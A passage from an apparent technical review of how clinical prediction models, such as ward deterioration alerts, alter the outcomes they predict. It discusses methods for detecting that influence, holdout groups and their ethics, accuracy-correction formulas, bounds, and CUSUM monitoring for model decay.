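How easily a test can detect influence also depends on how predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl simulated three kinds of influence, two of them on six public datasets. The easiest to detect was influence that occurs only when a prediction is wrong, partly because random predictions are often wrong. Adam and colleagues had simulated this kind of influence, with patients dying because a model had wrongly flagged them. They suggested checking whether a deployed model's sensitivity differs from its value on past data. Gower-Winter and Krempl rebuilt that check from its published description and found that it worked less consistently than their own test, even with ten times as many cases. An accurate model rarely makes the errors that produce the effect the check is designed to detect.

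Gower-Winter and Krempl tested this on data from real users, the Open Bandit Dataset from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN. They treated the position of a recommended item, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. For part of the data, the site had chosen each item's position at random. Position had a significant effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

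The men's result is modest evidence. If position had no effect in either test, at least one of the two would still give a p-value of 0.014 or less about 3% of the time. The effect is also tiny, with a phi coefficient of 0.004 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The formula gives about 120,000 cases per group as the number needed for an effect of that size. In repeated samples with N at 100,000, the test found the effect 52.3% of the time, which fits the power of only about one half that the formula gave earlier.

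Clicks were rare, and the test did better after the researchers discarded most of the recommendations that got no click. At N = 1,000, the detection rate in the men's data rose from 5% to 23.4%. Discarding recommendations doesn't reduce the number of random placements a site needs, because the site must still show many items to collect the clicks. The position of a shirt is also only a stand-in for a prediction, and the search experiment found far larger effects of position. The example is therefore more useful for understanding how the test behaves with rare outcomes than for judging how much predictions matter.

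### Effects that cancel

OPAB compares averages, so it can miss an influence that helps some people and harms others, as Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge. In an earlier variation on the ward example, treatment cut the risk from 40% to 20% for half of the alerted patients and raised it to 60% for the other half. The average is 40% with or without alerts, so the test would find a significant difference no more often than chance, however many patients it included. If the hospital knew how to tell the two halves apart, it would need only about 100 patients per group in each half to find both effects. OPAB can therefore show that predictions influence outcomes, but it can't rule out an influence.

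Studies of alerts for acute kidney injury suggest that this can happen in practice. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a review that pooled the available studies, concludes that the alerts are unlikely to reduce deaths by as much as 10%. Most of the studies found no effect on deaths, but two did. In one, the trial described earlier, deaths rose at non-teaching hospitals. In the other, alerts that came with care recommendations lowered mortality among patients with early-stage injury but not among those with the most severe stage.

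*For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes an earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania in which doctors received alerts for 1,201 patients and gave usual care to 1,192 others. Neither treatment nor outcomes differed between the groups. A later analysis of the same data used uplift modelling, which estimates how much the alert changes each patient's outcome instead of predicting the outcome itself. It identified older patients, women and people with low initial creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, as the most likely to benefit.

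Subgroup findings like this need a new trial to confirm them. An analyst who tests 20 subgroups at the 5% level can expect one significant result even if the alerts have no effect. It is safer to name a few subgroups before the test begins and recruit enough patients in each.

### Is it acceptable to predict at random?

Gower-Winter and Krempl's method would assign an alert to half of the ward's patients, whatever their vital signs. Each month, 400 low-risk patients would get a pointless alert, while 100 high-risk patients would get none. The hospital can avoid the pointless alerts by randomizing only among the 200 patients with high risk scores. For 80% power, this would take 150 patients per group, compared with about 830 for a test of all patients, if alerts helped low-risk patients in the same proportion. Since one patient in five has a high score, both tests would last between six and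 eight weeks, but the narrower one would send about 150 alerts instead of 830.

If alerts work as assumed, withholding them from 150 high-scoring patients means about 23 more deteriorations than alerting everyone. This is a strong objection to the test once a hospital knows that its alerts help. The objection is much weaker before launch, because nobody receives alerts yet and the test provides them to half of its patients.

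Hospitals often don't know whether alerts help, and non-randomized trials can make them look better than they are. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a randomized trial of kidney-injury alerts, seven of ten earlier non-randomized trials reported better outcomes. The three earlier randomized trials found less benefit and some possible harm, including more dialysis among surgical patients in one trial. With evidence like this, a hospital that shows the alert to everyone is also running an experiment, but without a control group to measure the alert's effect.

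Some predictions should never be assigned at random. A random prediction of death could lead doctors to withdraw life support from a comatose patient who would have woken. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that random credit scores would mean random interest rates, which regulators don't currently allow.

Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is subtle and testing for it is unethical or too expensive, deploying the model may be inappropriate unless another method can detect the effect. This seems too strict as a general rule. A small effect on clicks matters little, and a hospital might reasonably accept some uncertainty about an alert that only prompts a nurse to check on a patient. The rule makes more sense where a wrong prediction can cause someone to miss treatment.

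Staff who see both groups can also bias a test on a ward. Nurses may learn from the alerts which signs to look for and start noticing them in patients without an alert. The control group then improves too, and the test underestimates the effect. The hospital could randomize whole wards instead, but it would need many more patients because those on the same ward share staff and routines.

### Small amounts of noise

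A gentler approach keeps the model's predictions and adds a little random noise to each. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed it in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) for large systems in which many models feed into each other and nobody knows all the ways a prediction might affect the data. In their example, a search engine learns that people click often on news, and then promotes results that it classifies as newsy. The promotion brings more clicks, which make the results look even newsier.

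Each day, the system publishes its prediction plus a random amount ν. The next day, the analyst checks whether tomorrow's predictions are higher for cases that happened to get a positive ν. If each unit of today's prediction adds β to tomorrow's, the estimate of β is

β = Cov(tomorrow's prediction, ν) / Var(ν)

This works because ν is unrelated to anything else about the case, so it can affect tomorrow's prediction only through feedback. The uncertainty in the estimate depends on the size of the noise relative to the natural variation in predictions. If the noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of the predictions, detecting a β of 0.2 with 80% power requires about 19,600 cases. Wager and colleagues reduced this number by first using today's prediction to forecast tomorrow's. If that forecast explains three quarters of the variation, about 4,900 cases are enough. They also extended the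 method to feedback that isn't proportional to the prediction and tried it on a model in use in a search engine.

Adding more noise to the predictions makes the feedback easier to measure, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that it also degrades the predictions people use. Unlike a hospital, a search engine has enough traffic to measure the feedback with very little noise.

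The method measures the effect of predictions on later predictions, so it would miss a treatment that prevents a deterioration without altering the patient's later inputs. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that one can't determine the effect on outcomes from sequences of predictions alone. An analyst could compare the noise with the outcomes instead. On a ward with an alert threshold, a little noise would change the alert only for patients whose scores were close to the threshold, which amounts to a small randomized trial among those patients.

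### Comparing cases on either side of a threshold

The regression discontinuity designs described earlier, for a hospital alert and for Wisconsin's dropout warnings, do much the same without adding any noise. Vital signs vary from one reading to the next, so it is partly luck whether a patient scores just above or just below the threshold. The effect of the alert on patients at the threshold is the difference between two rates, the one approached from scores above it and the one approached from scores below:

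effect at c = lim(s↓c) P(Y | score = s) − lim(s↑c) P(Y | score = s)

*Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* calls the design sharp if the threshold alone determines who gets the treatment, and fuzzy if it only makes the treatment more likely. If a ward alert goes off for every patient above the threshold but staff treat only three quarters of them, the design is sharp for the alert and fuzzy for the treatment. If the event rate falls from 40% to 25% at the threshold, the alert reduces it by 15 percentage points. Dividing by 0.75 gives a reduction of 20 points from the treatment among the patients who receive it, assuming that the alert has no other effect.

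Medicine has many such thresholds. *Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* uses a predicted risk of 20%, above which British family doctors were supposed to prescribe statins, though they didn't always do so. *Abnormal Flagging of Prostate Specific Antigen Screening Tests* applies the design to a laboratory flag. Two men whose results fall just either side of the upper limit of normal have practically the same risk of prostate cancer, but only the man above the limit has his result labelled "abnormal". If doctors order many more follow-up tests for him, the label itself has changed his care.

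*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the hospital study of the Epic Deterioration Index, is a careful example. It compared patients whose highest score during their stay was above or below the alert threshold of 65 out of 100. The main analysis used the 963 patients within 7 points of the threshold. The estimated fall in escalations was the 10.4 percentage points described earlier, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1 points. When the researchers included patients more than 9 points from the threshold, the interval included zero. For deaths alone, the estimated reduction was 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 5.6-point rise.

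The researchers checked the design by comparing patients on either side of the threshold, who were similar in age and other illnesses. In the most useful check, they repeated the analysis on scores that the system had calculated but not shown to staff. Among the 1,731 patients with these hidden scores, the event rate was 2.7 points higher above the threshold (−3.7 to 9.1), so there was no sign of a drop without the alerts.

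Using each patient's highest score can make the alert look less effective than it is. If an alert at 66 leads to treatment that stops a patient's score from reaching 80, that very sick patient is counted among those just above the threshold. The researchers found no unusual cluster of patients there, which suggests that this happened rarely.

This design gives nobody a wrong prediction and needs only stored scores and outcomes, so a hospital can often apply it to an alert that is already running. But it uses few of the patients, here about a tenth, and its result applies only to them. It also needs scores that vary smoothly. If the ward's model reported only two risks, 40% and 2.5%, no patient would be near its 30% threshold. The Epic study suggests changing the threshold from time to time, which would show whether the alert also works for patients at higher or lower risk.

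## How can a model's accuracy be estimated once its alerts have changed the outcomes?

Even if a hospital knows that its alerts prevent deteriorations, it can measure the model's accuracy only by comparing the alerts with what would have happened without the model. Nobody can observe that for patients treated because of an alert. The ward's records show 50 deteriorations among 200 alerted patients, and the hospital has to estimate that there would have been 80 without the model.

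### Without the model or without treatment

On the ward, the outcome without the model is the same as the outcome without treatment, but in most hospitals doctors already treat some of these patients. Suppose half of the ward's 200 high-scoring patients would deteriorate if untreated, and treatment halves that risk. Before the model arrived, staff treated 80 of the 200, chosen regardless of risk. With the alerts, they treat all 200.

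| | Patients treated | Deteriorations among 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 100 (50%) |
| Usual care without the model | 80 | 80 (40%) |
| Care with the alerts | 200 | 50 (25%) |

The model's positive predictive value is 50% when measured against outcomes without treatment and 40% when measured against outcomes under usual care. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs the first figure, while a hospital deciding whether the alerts add anything needs the second, because doctors were already preventing 20 of the deteriorations without alerts. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that developers state which treatment conditions their predictions assume, as part of a formal definition called the prediction estimand.

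Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues and Ansari and colleagues both choose as their target the outcome patients would have had without the model. A drawback of this target is that usual care changes over time. If doctors learned to treat 120 of these patients without any alert, the rate without the model would fall to 35%, and the model's accuracy would fall too, although the patients would be just as ill.

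### Running the model silently

Before launch, a hospital can observe outcomes that the model has not influenced by running it silently, computing scores on live patients but hiding them from staff. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for running researchers' models inside Stanford's medical records and reports a silent test of 12 models between 11 January and 15 February 2023. Whenever a doctor signed an order for a common blood test, a model predicted whether the result would be abnormal.

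All 12 models had a lower AUROC on live patients than on past records, by an average of 4.7 percentage points. The haemoglobin model fell from 88% to 83%, and the sodium model from 79% to 71%. The predictions can't have caused this, because no doctor saw them. Corbin and colleagues suggest that the patients may have changed, that some data in the research database weren't available when the predictions were made, and that the live data didn't map perfectly onto the inputs the models had learned from.

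Treatment lowers the ward's measured AUROC by 5.7 points, not much more than the average fall in the Stanford test. A hospital that compared its first months of live use with past records could therefore mistake a faulty data feed for the effect of successful treatment. A silent trial gives the hospital a fairer baseline. Stanford's silent trial cost less than $300 in computing, not counting staff.

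The silent trial's result holds only for the weeks it ran. If a milder infection reaches the ward two years later, the estimated positive predictive value of 40% will not reflect the change. The hospital could hide the alerts again for a month each year, but this would mean 30 more deteriorations on the ward. Accuracy measured in a winter month also may not represent the rest of the year.

### Holding back some alerts

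A holdout group runs alongside normal use, so its data come from the same period. The hospital chooses some patients at random and computes their predictions as usual, but doesn't show them to staff. If staff treat these patients as they would have without a model, the predictions don't affect the outcomes, and accuracy estimates from this group are unbiased.

On the ward, the hospital needs to withhold only alerts, because it assumes that the model doesn't affect patients who aren't flagged. If it withholds one alert in ten and the model flags 2,400 of 12,000 patients in a year, 240 flagged patients go without an alert. If 96 of them deteriorate, the positive predictive value is 40%, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

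To estimate sensitivity, the hospital counts each of the 96 deteriorations among held-back patients ten times, because each of these patients stands for ten flagged ones. Adding the 240 deteriorations among the 9,600 patients the model did not flag gives a total of 1,200, of which the model flagged 960, or 80%. The margin of error is about 3 points. If the hospital used only a random tenth of all patients, it would hold back just as many alerts, but the margin would be about 7 points. DEPLOYR can randomize which predictions it displays, and Corbin and colleagues suggest combining this with the same kind of weighting to recover a model's true performance.

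With no alert, 96 of the 240 patients deteriorate instead of 60, so the estimate costs 36 deteriorations a year. A smaller group would cost less and give a less precise answer. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worked out how to make this trade-off when the hospital wants to use the group to retrain the model. If N is the number of people and n the size of the holdout group, the total cost is

cost = k₁ × n + k₂(n) × (N − n)

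Here k₁ is the average cost for a person without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a person whose score comes from a model trained on n held-out cases. As n grows, more people go without a score, but everyone else gets a better one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, if the improvements diminish as n grows, there is a single best n between the extremes.

Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors use a risk score to decide who should take aspirin to prevent it. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size for the holdout group was 10,271 women (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), or about 2.6%. A second method, which makes fewer assumptions, gave 13,313. These figures come partly from synthetic data, so they illustrate the method and shouldn't guide a real programme.

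If the model's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the holdout group, the best size grows only with the square root of the total population N. Four times as many people need a holdout group only twice as large, so small hospitals must hold back a larger share of their patients. The paper also recommends erring toward a larger group, because losses rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too large.

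The same group can be used to measure accuracy, although the formula doesn't optimise for this. If about 2.4% of women develop pre-eclampsia, 10,271 women would include roughly 250 cases. That is enough to estimate the score's sensitivity to within about 6 percentage points, but too few to compare its sensitivity across small groups of patients.

### Is a holdout group ethical?

Ansari and colleagues object that once clinicians rely on an alert, it becomes part of standard care, and withholding it may put patients at risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that refusing to use a holdout group, a set of patients whose alerts are withheld, can be worse, because the group limits the harm to its members, while a model that nobody can safely update becomes less accurate for everyone.

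Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, conclude that whether it is ethical to withhold scores for a holdout group depends on the model. They compare SPARRA, a Scottish score for the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, with the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Family doctors see SPARRA scores monthly and consider them alongside much other information, so a missing score is unlikely to do immediate harm. Without a sepsis alert, a patient could die within hours, and patients that ill can't properly consent to being in a holdout group. Chislett and colleagues consider a holdout group for the sepsis model a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent.

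Asking for consent also weakens the estimate. People who volunteer to go without a score probably differ from those who don't, so accuracy among volunteers may not apply to other patients. A health service could randomize whole hospitals or districts so that neighbours get the same care, but this would create what Chislett and colleagues call "postcode lotteries", and the chosen districts might not represent the rest.

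They assume that the score helps when they argue against the sepsis holdout. They say a holdout group can't rely on equipoise, the genuine uncertainty that justifies randomizing patients in a trial. Either doctors have shown that the score improves care, so there is no uncertainty, or it doesn't improve care, so there is no reason to use it. They leave out the common case, discussed earlier, in which nobody knows whether an alert helps. A hospital in that position can defend a holdout group on the same grounds as a trial, even for a serious condition.

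Hospitals that haven't launched a model yet have an easier option, the stepped wedge trial. Every site eventually gets the model but starts at a random time, and the sites still waiting serve as the holdout group, so nobody loses alerts they already had. Chislett and colleagues mention a trial of this kind for a model predicting emergency admissions in Welsh primary care. The comparison ends when the last site starts, so, like a silent trial, this design can't measure accuracy in later years.

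### Why adding treatment as an input fails

A hospital could try using its treatment records to avoid withholding anything. The simplest approach is to add treatment as an input to the model, then use the model to predict each patient's risk with that input set to "no". Ansari and colleagues cite Lenert and colleagues' 2019 paper as a source of this approach. It fails if staff treat sicker patients more often and the model's inputs don't capture how much sicker those patients are.

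Suppose 100 of the ward's 200 high-scoring patients look frail to a nurse. Without treatment, the frail patients have a 60% risk and the others 20%, which averages 40% as before. The model gives them all the same score. Treatment halves the risk in both groups, and staff treat 90 of the frail patients and 10 of the others.

| | Frail | Others | Deteriorations | Event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 90 | 10 | 28 of 100 | 28% |
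| Untreated | 10 | 90 | 24 of 100 | 24% |

A model with treatment as an input learns that treated patients do worse. If the hospital sets that input to "no" for everyone, the model predicts that 24% would deteriorate untreated, when the true figure is 40%. This attempted correction is further from the truth than the recorded positive predictive value of 26%. Ansari and colleagues warn more generally that treatment often raises the predicted risk in ordinary prediction models.

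The PREDICT model described earlier has the same fault, since changing a patient's entry for blood-pressure drugs from yes to no lowers the predicted risk. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) notes that models commonly give these drugs a coefficient with the opposite sign to their real effect. A developer can hold the coefficient at its real value, taken from trials for example, but the model then predicts less accurately for patients as they are. The paper proposes a model with two components. One predicts risk at the first visit under the patient's current treatment, and the other estimates only how later changes in treatment would alter that risk.

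A different error arises when the model also includes consequences of the treatment. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults, in which smokers appeared to have a lower risk than non-smokers. One likely reason is that the model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking causes, so part of smoking's harm was attributed to those diseases. Its developers warned against interpreting the results causally, but French policymakers nearly left smokers out of their measures to shield vulnerable people. A ward model that included blood pressure measured after treatment could underestimate the treatment's effect in the same way.

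If the hospital records frailty, it can get a better estimate by weighting patients. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) develops this approach to estimate how accurate a model would be if nobody, or everybody, were treated. The method stops counting patients once they depart from the treatment plan being evaluated, and gives more weight to those who stay on it when similar patients usually don't. On the ward, only one in ten frail patients went untreated, so each untreated frail patient counts ten times, and their 6 deteriorations become 60. Nine in ten of the other patients went untreated, so their 18 deteriorations become 20. The total is 80 of 200, or 40%, which is correct.

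However, half of this estimate comes from 10 people, and the margin of error is about 16 points either way. If frailty isn't in the records, weighting can't correct for it. Using the untreated patients without weighting gives 24%, which is why Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues insist that flagged patients whom staff did not treat are no substitute for a holdout group.

### Correcting the recorded figures

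Ansari and colleagues leave the model alone and correct its measured accuracy. Let D mean that a patient's recorded outcome is deterioration, D₀ that the patient would have deteriorated without the model, and A that the model raised an alert. The model's effect per patient is

e = P(D) − P(D₀)

On the ward, 7% of patients deteriorate with the model and 10% would have without it, so e is −0.03. The overall rate without the model is an average over patients with and without alerts:

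P(D₀) = P(D₀ | A) × P(A) + P(D₀ | no A) × P(no A)

If the model affects patients only through its alerts, those without an alert have the same outcomes either way. Their recorded event rate is then also their rate without the model, and the whole of e comes from the alerted patients. Dividing e by the share of patients with an alert gives the change in their event rate, so

positive predictive value = P(D | A) − e / P(A)

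The other corrections follow in the same way. With m as the share of all patients who deteriorate without having had an alert, 0.02 on the ward, they are

sensitivity = 1 − m / (P(D) − e)

specificity = (P(no A) − m) / (1 − P(D) + e)

| Measure | Recorded | Calculation | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 0.25 + 0.03 / 0.2 | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 71.4% | 1 − 0.02 / (0.07 + 0.03) | 80% |
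| Specificity | 83.9% | 0.78 / (0.93 − 0.03) | 86.7% |
| Negative predictive value | 97.5% | no correction | 97.5% |

The hospital can't look up e, because it doesn't know the 10% once the alerts are running. Ansari and colleagues therefore build it from treatment records. Let T be the share of all patients who get the treatment, and E the average effect of the treatment on those who get it. Then

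e = E(after launch) × T(after launch) − E(before launch) × T(before launch)

The reasoning divides patients into four groups: those who would be treated with or without the model, those who would be treated in neither case, those treated only because of the model, and those no longer treated because of it. The model changes nothing for the first two groups. The third group gains the treatment's effect, and the fourth loses it. Adding up these changes cancels the terms for patients treated in both cases, leaving only the totals before and after launch.

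On the ward where staff treated no patients before launch, they treat 15% afterward, and treatment lowers those patients' risk from 40% to 20%. The calculation is −0.20 × 0.15 = −0.03. On the ward where staff already treated 80 patients, treatment lowers risk by 25 points, and the calculation is −0.25 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.08 = −0.03. Without the second term, the result would be −0.05 and the corrected positive predictive value would be 50%, which is the value for no treatment. The second term therefore makes usual care the standard.

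The formula uses only the number of patients who got the treatment before and after launch and how much it helped them. It therefore answers an objection from Chislett and colleagues, who doubt that causal methods can work in practice because nobody can say how much a score influenced a doctor's decision.

The correction also distinguishes between the two wards whose records looked identical in the earlier discussion of measured accuracy. On the ward with the milder infection, staff ignored the alerts, so treatment didn't increase and e is zero. The positive predictive value therefore stays at 25% after correction, and the hospital learns that its model really has become less accurate.

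### What the correction depends on

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. The table shows what the ward would conclude from different estimates when the true effect is −20 points.

| Effect of treatment that the hospital uses | e | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 25% | 71.4% | 83.9% |
| −10 points | −0.015 | 32.5% | 76.5% | 85.2% |
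| −20 points | −0.03 | 40% | 80% | 86.7% |
| −30 points | −0.045 | 47.5% | 82.6% | 88.1% |

Positive predictive value is the metric most sensitive to bias in the estimated treatment effect. If that bias, b, is the same before and after launch, the error in the estimated positive predictive value is −b × (T after − T before) / P(A). The preprint omits the minus sign, but its formula for positive predictive value requires one.

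Hospitals usually estimate treatment effects by comparing treated and untreated patients, and in the frailty example that comparison makes a helpful treatment look harmful. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that no test can rule out unmeasured differences like frailty. They point out that the error nearly vanishes when the number of treatments is fixed, as with beds in a full intensive care unit, because T can't rise. But that result also assumes that the bias is the same before and after launch. Doctors who follow alerts rely more on recorded inputs and less on their own impressions, so the bias may shrink after launch and no longer cancel.

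The evidence for the method comes from simulations, in which its estimates closely matched the true values in all four scenarios. But the simulations left out the main danger, which is that clinicians may choose whom to treat using characteristics that only they can see. Each simulated patient had such characteristics, and they affected the outcome, but the simulated clinicians gave them zero weight in deciding whom to treat. Frail patients with no record of frailty, for example, were no more likely to get treatment than anyone else. The results confirm the algebra but can't show how well the correction would work with real doctors.

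Ansari and colleagues suggest that the effect of a treatment often stays constant, so a hospital may need to estimate it only once. This is doubtful for an effect measured in percentage points, because such an effect depends on the underlying risk, and drift changes that risk. Suppose the milder infection lowers the untreated risk of alerted patients to 25%, and staff still treat 150 of the 200. Treatment that halves the risk now lowers it by 12.5 points, and about 31 patients deteriorate. If the hospital still assumes a 20-point reduction, its corrected positive predictive value is 30.6% instead of 25%, which understates the decline by about a third. A relative effect, such as a halving of the risk, would be more reliable to reuse.

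Other changes in care can also distort the estimate. If a new laboratory marker leads staff to treat patients who had no alert, and this prevents 10 of their 20 deteriorations, the model seems to miss fewer cases and its corrected sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%. Ansari and colleagues deal with this by taking the event rate for patients without alerts from the records before launch. This restores the sensitivity to 80%, provided these patients' underlying risk hasn't changed. If their event rate halved because their illness had become milder, using the pre-launch rate would make the model look worse than it is.

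The formulas also fail if the model affects patients who received no alert. In the earlier example, 10 more of these patients deteriorated because nurses were busy. The correction treats those 10 as cases the model missed and gives a sensitivity of 72.7% instead of 80%.

Ansari and colleagues calculate the AUROC by applying the correction formulas at every threshold, but the assumption behind the formulas holds only at the threshold in use or below it. Suppose the ward's alerted patients consist of 100 with an untreated risk of 50% and 100 with an untreated risk of 30%. A higher threshold that flagged only the first group would have a sensitivity of 50%. But the second group had alerts too, and treatment prevented about 11 of their 30 deteriorations, so the formula counts too few missed cases and gives 61%. A hospital could avoid this by estimating the effect of treatment separately for each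 range of scores.

Finally, the method covers only models that make one prediction per patient. Many hospital models score patients repeatedly, and their later scores already reflect treatment. Ansari and colleagues leave these models to future work.

### Bounds when the effect is uncertain

A hospital that doesn't trust its estimate of the treatment effect can report a range for the model's performance. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) does this for settings in which a decision determines whether the outcome is observed, as when a bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants. The analyst sets a limit on how much risk could differ between cases with and without observed outcomes after accounting for the recorded inputs, then calculates every performance value that fits this limit.

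On the ward, 50 of the alerted patients got no treatment, and 20 of them (40%) deteriorated. Suppose the hospital assumes that the 150 treated patients, if untreated, would have deteriorated at a rate within 10 percentage points of this, between 30% and 50%. Then between 65 and 95 of the 200 alerted patients would have deteriorated without treatment, and the positive predictive value is between 32.5% and 47.5%. Without this assumption, it could be anywhere from 10% to 85%.

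The data can't show whether the limit is right. In the frailty example, the untreated patients have an event rate of 24%, and the treated ones would have had a rate of 56% without treatment. A hospital that allowed a gap of 10 points would get a range of 19% to 29%, which misses the true value of 40%. Allowing 40 points would give a range of 12% to 44%, which includes the true value but is much wider. Nurses who know how they choose patients may judge the gap better than an analyst who sees only the records.

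Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, put bounds on how patients would fare with a new model that a hospital can't afford to test in a trial. They use data from the hospital's earlier randomized trial of a less accurate model. The method assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. It also assumes that doctors place more trust in a model with a better record on similar patients, and that this trust improves outcomes when the prediction is right and worsens them when it is wrong.

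Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients survived in a trial of a model that helps radiologists read chest X-rays, and that doctors would trust a new model equally. The new model gives the same diagnosis as the old one for 850 of the patients, of whom 774 survived. It corrects the old model's mistake for 100 patients, of whom 80 survived, and makes a new mistake for 50, of whom 46 survived.

| | Survivors with the old model | Fewest with the new model | Most with the new model |
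|---|---|---|---|
| Same diagnosis (850) | 774 | 774 | 774 |
| Newly correct (100) | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Newly wrong (50) | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| Total | 900 | 854 | 920 |

Without the assumption about correct predictions, the total could be from 774 to 924. The assumption narrows this range considerably, but the range still includes 900, so we can't tell whether the new model is better. If the new model corrected the 100 mistakes and made no new ones, its total couldn't be lower than the old model's.

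Data from the trial can sometimes disprove these assumptions. If patients did better with a model that was wrong about them than with one that was right, then correct predictions don't always lead to outcomes at least as good as those from incorrect ones. The opposite result doesn't prove the assumption, which may still be false for the new model.

The method requires a true answer that the prediction can't change, such as whether a patient had pneumonia when the X-ray was taken. It therefore suits diagnostic models, for which a hospital can establish the right answer later. On the ward, the alert changes whether the patient deteriorates, so these bounds can't recover the model's accuracy. The bounds also estimate the effect on patients rather than the model's accuracy.

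## How can real deterioration be caught over time, and what do regulators ask?

A holdout group or a correction formula can show how accurate a model was last year. A hospital also needs to notice when a model begins to decay, for example because a new infection has changed the risks the model learned. But staff keep treating the patients the model flags, and their treatment can change the recorded outcomes enough to hide the decay, an effect called masking.

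Suppose a more dangerous infection spreads on the ward over three months while staff come to trust the alerts more. Treatment still halves the risk, and staff choose whom to treat regardless of risk.

| Month | Alerted patients' risk without treatment | Alerted patients treated | Alerted patients who deteriorate | Untreated alerted patients who deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 150 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 20 of 50 |
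| 2 | 45% | 178 of 200 | 50 of 200 | 10 of 22 |
| 3 | 50% | 200 of 200 | 50 of 200 | No untreated patients |

The recorded event rate is 25% every month, even though the model's estimate of 40% is 10 points too low by the third month. If staff went back to ignoring the alerts, 100 of these patients would deteriorate instead of 80. The last column can be used to detect the change because treatment did not alter the outcomes of the untreated patients. However, there are fewer untreated patients as trust in the alerts rises, which makes this check less reliable.

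### A chart that adds up errors

In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), Feng, Gossmann and colleagues monitor a model using only the patients whom clinicians leave on standard care. Their procedure uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a quality inspection tool from the 1950s. It suits models that predict what will happen under standard care, such as TREWS, a sepsis alert that estimates the risk of septic shock if a patient gets no additional treatment.

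In its simplest form, the chart adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions. If the model predicts a 40% risk, a patient who deteriorates adds 0.6 to the total and a patient who doesn't subtracts 0.4. As long as the true risk is 40%, these cancel out on average. If the true risk rises to 50%, the total grows by an average of 0.1 per patient. With 50 untreated alerted patients a month, it grows by about 5 in the first month, which is hard to distinguish from chance because chance alone typically moves it by about 3.5 in either direction. After six months, the total has grown by about 30, while the typical chance movement is only about 8.5, so the change is clear.

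Since nobody knows when a change will begin, the chart calculates the total from every possible starting point up to the present and keeps the one furthest from zero, in either direction. With a single fixed starting point, a run of healthy patients in the spring could cancel out the first signs of trouble in the autumn. Because totals below zero also count, the chart can detect a milder infection too.

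An alarm goes off when the largest total crosses a control limit. To set the limit, the procedure uses the predictions for the monitored patients to simulate their outcomes many times, as if nothing had changed. It then chooses a limit that only a planned share of these simulated histories would have crossed by that date. A hospital might allow a 10% chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period, whereas the input monitor described earlier had a 5% chance every month. The limit also adjusts when clinicians change how many patients they treat, because it depends on the predictions for the patients who went untreated.

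A hospital often doesn't know exactly how accurate its model is at the start. The procedure then estimates the accuracy from an initial group of patients and updates the estimate as more arrive, comparing each new patient with an estimate based on earlier ones. In the simulations, the false alarm rate was above the planned 10% when the initial group was small and fell to 10% as the group grew.

### What the chart assumes about clinicians

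The chart remains valid even if clinicians' trust changes over time. This is useful because, as Feng and colleagues note, researchers studying TREWS found that clinicians' use of the alerts depended on their earlier experience with them. The hospital also doesn't need to know or estimate how likely each patient was to get treatment.

The chart does this by comparing outcomes with predictions at each level of risk rather than tracking an overall error rate. On the ward, 50 high-scoring and 800 low-scoring patients go untreated, and 40 of the 850 deteriorate (4.7%). If staff treat 30 more of the high-scoring patients, the rate among the untreated falls to 28 of 820 (3.4%), although no patient's risk has changed. The rate among untreated high-scoring patients stays at 40%.

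This reasoning requires one of two assumptions. The simpler is conditional exchangeability: treated and untreated patients with the same score would have the same risk without treatment. A hospital can relax it by comparing patients who also share other recorded facts that influence treatment. The assumption fails in the earlier example of frail patients, where nurses chose whom to treat for unrecorded reasons and the untreated had an event rate of 24%, although the true risk without treatment was 40%.

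The other assumption allows such a gap as long as it stays constant in percentage points. If the infection added 10 points to everyone's risk, the true rate would rise from 40% to 50% and the rate among untreated patients from 24% to 34%. The chart would show the correct rise even though both of its figures were too low. A constant gap is a strong requirement, though. If a milder infection halved every patient's risk, the true rate would fall by 20 points but the rate among untreated patients by only 12.

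Growing trust in the model could break this assumption too. Suppose staff in the frailty example stop relying on their own impressions and treat half of the frail patients and half of the others. The number of treatments stays the same, but the event rate among untreated patients rises from 24% to 40%, and the chart may raise an alarm although nobody has become sicker. The procedure therefore still works when staff change how often they follow the model, but not when they change how they use information missing from the records.

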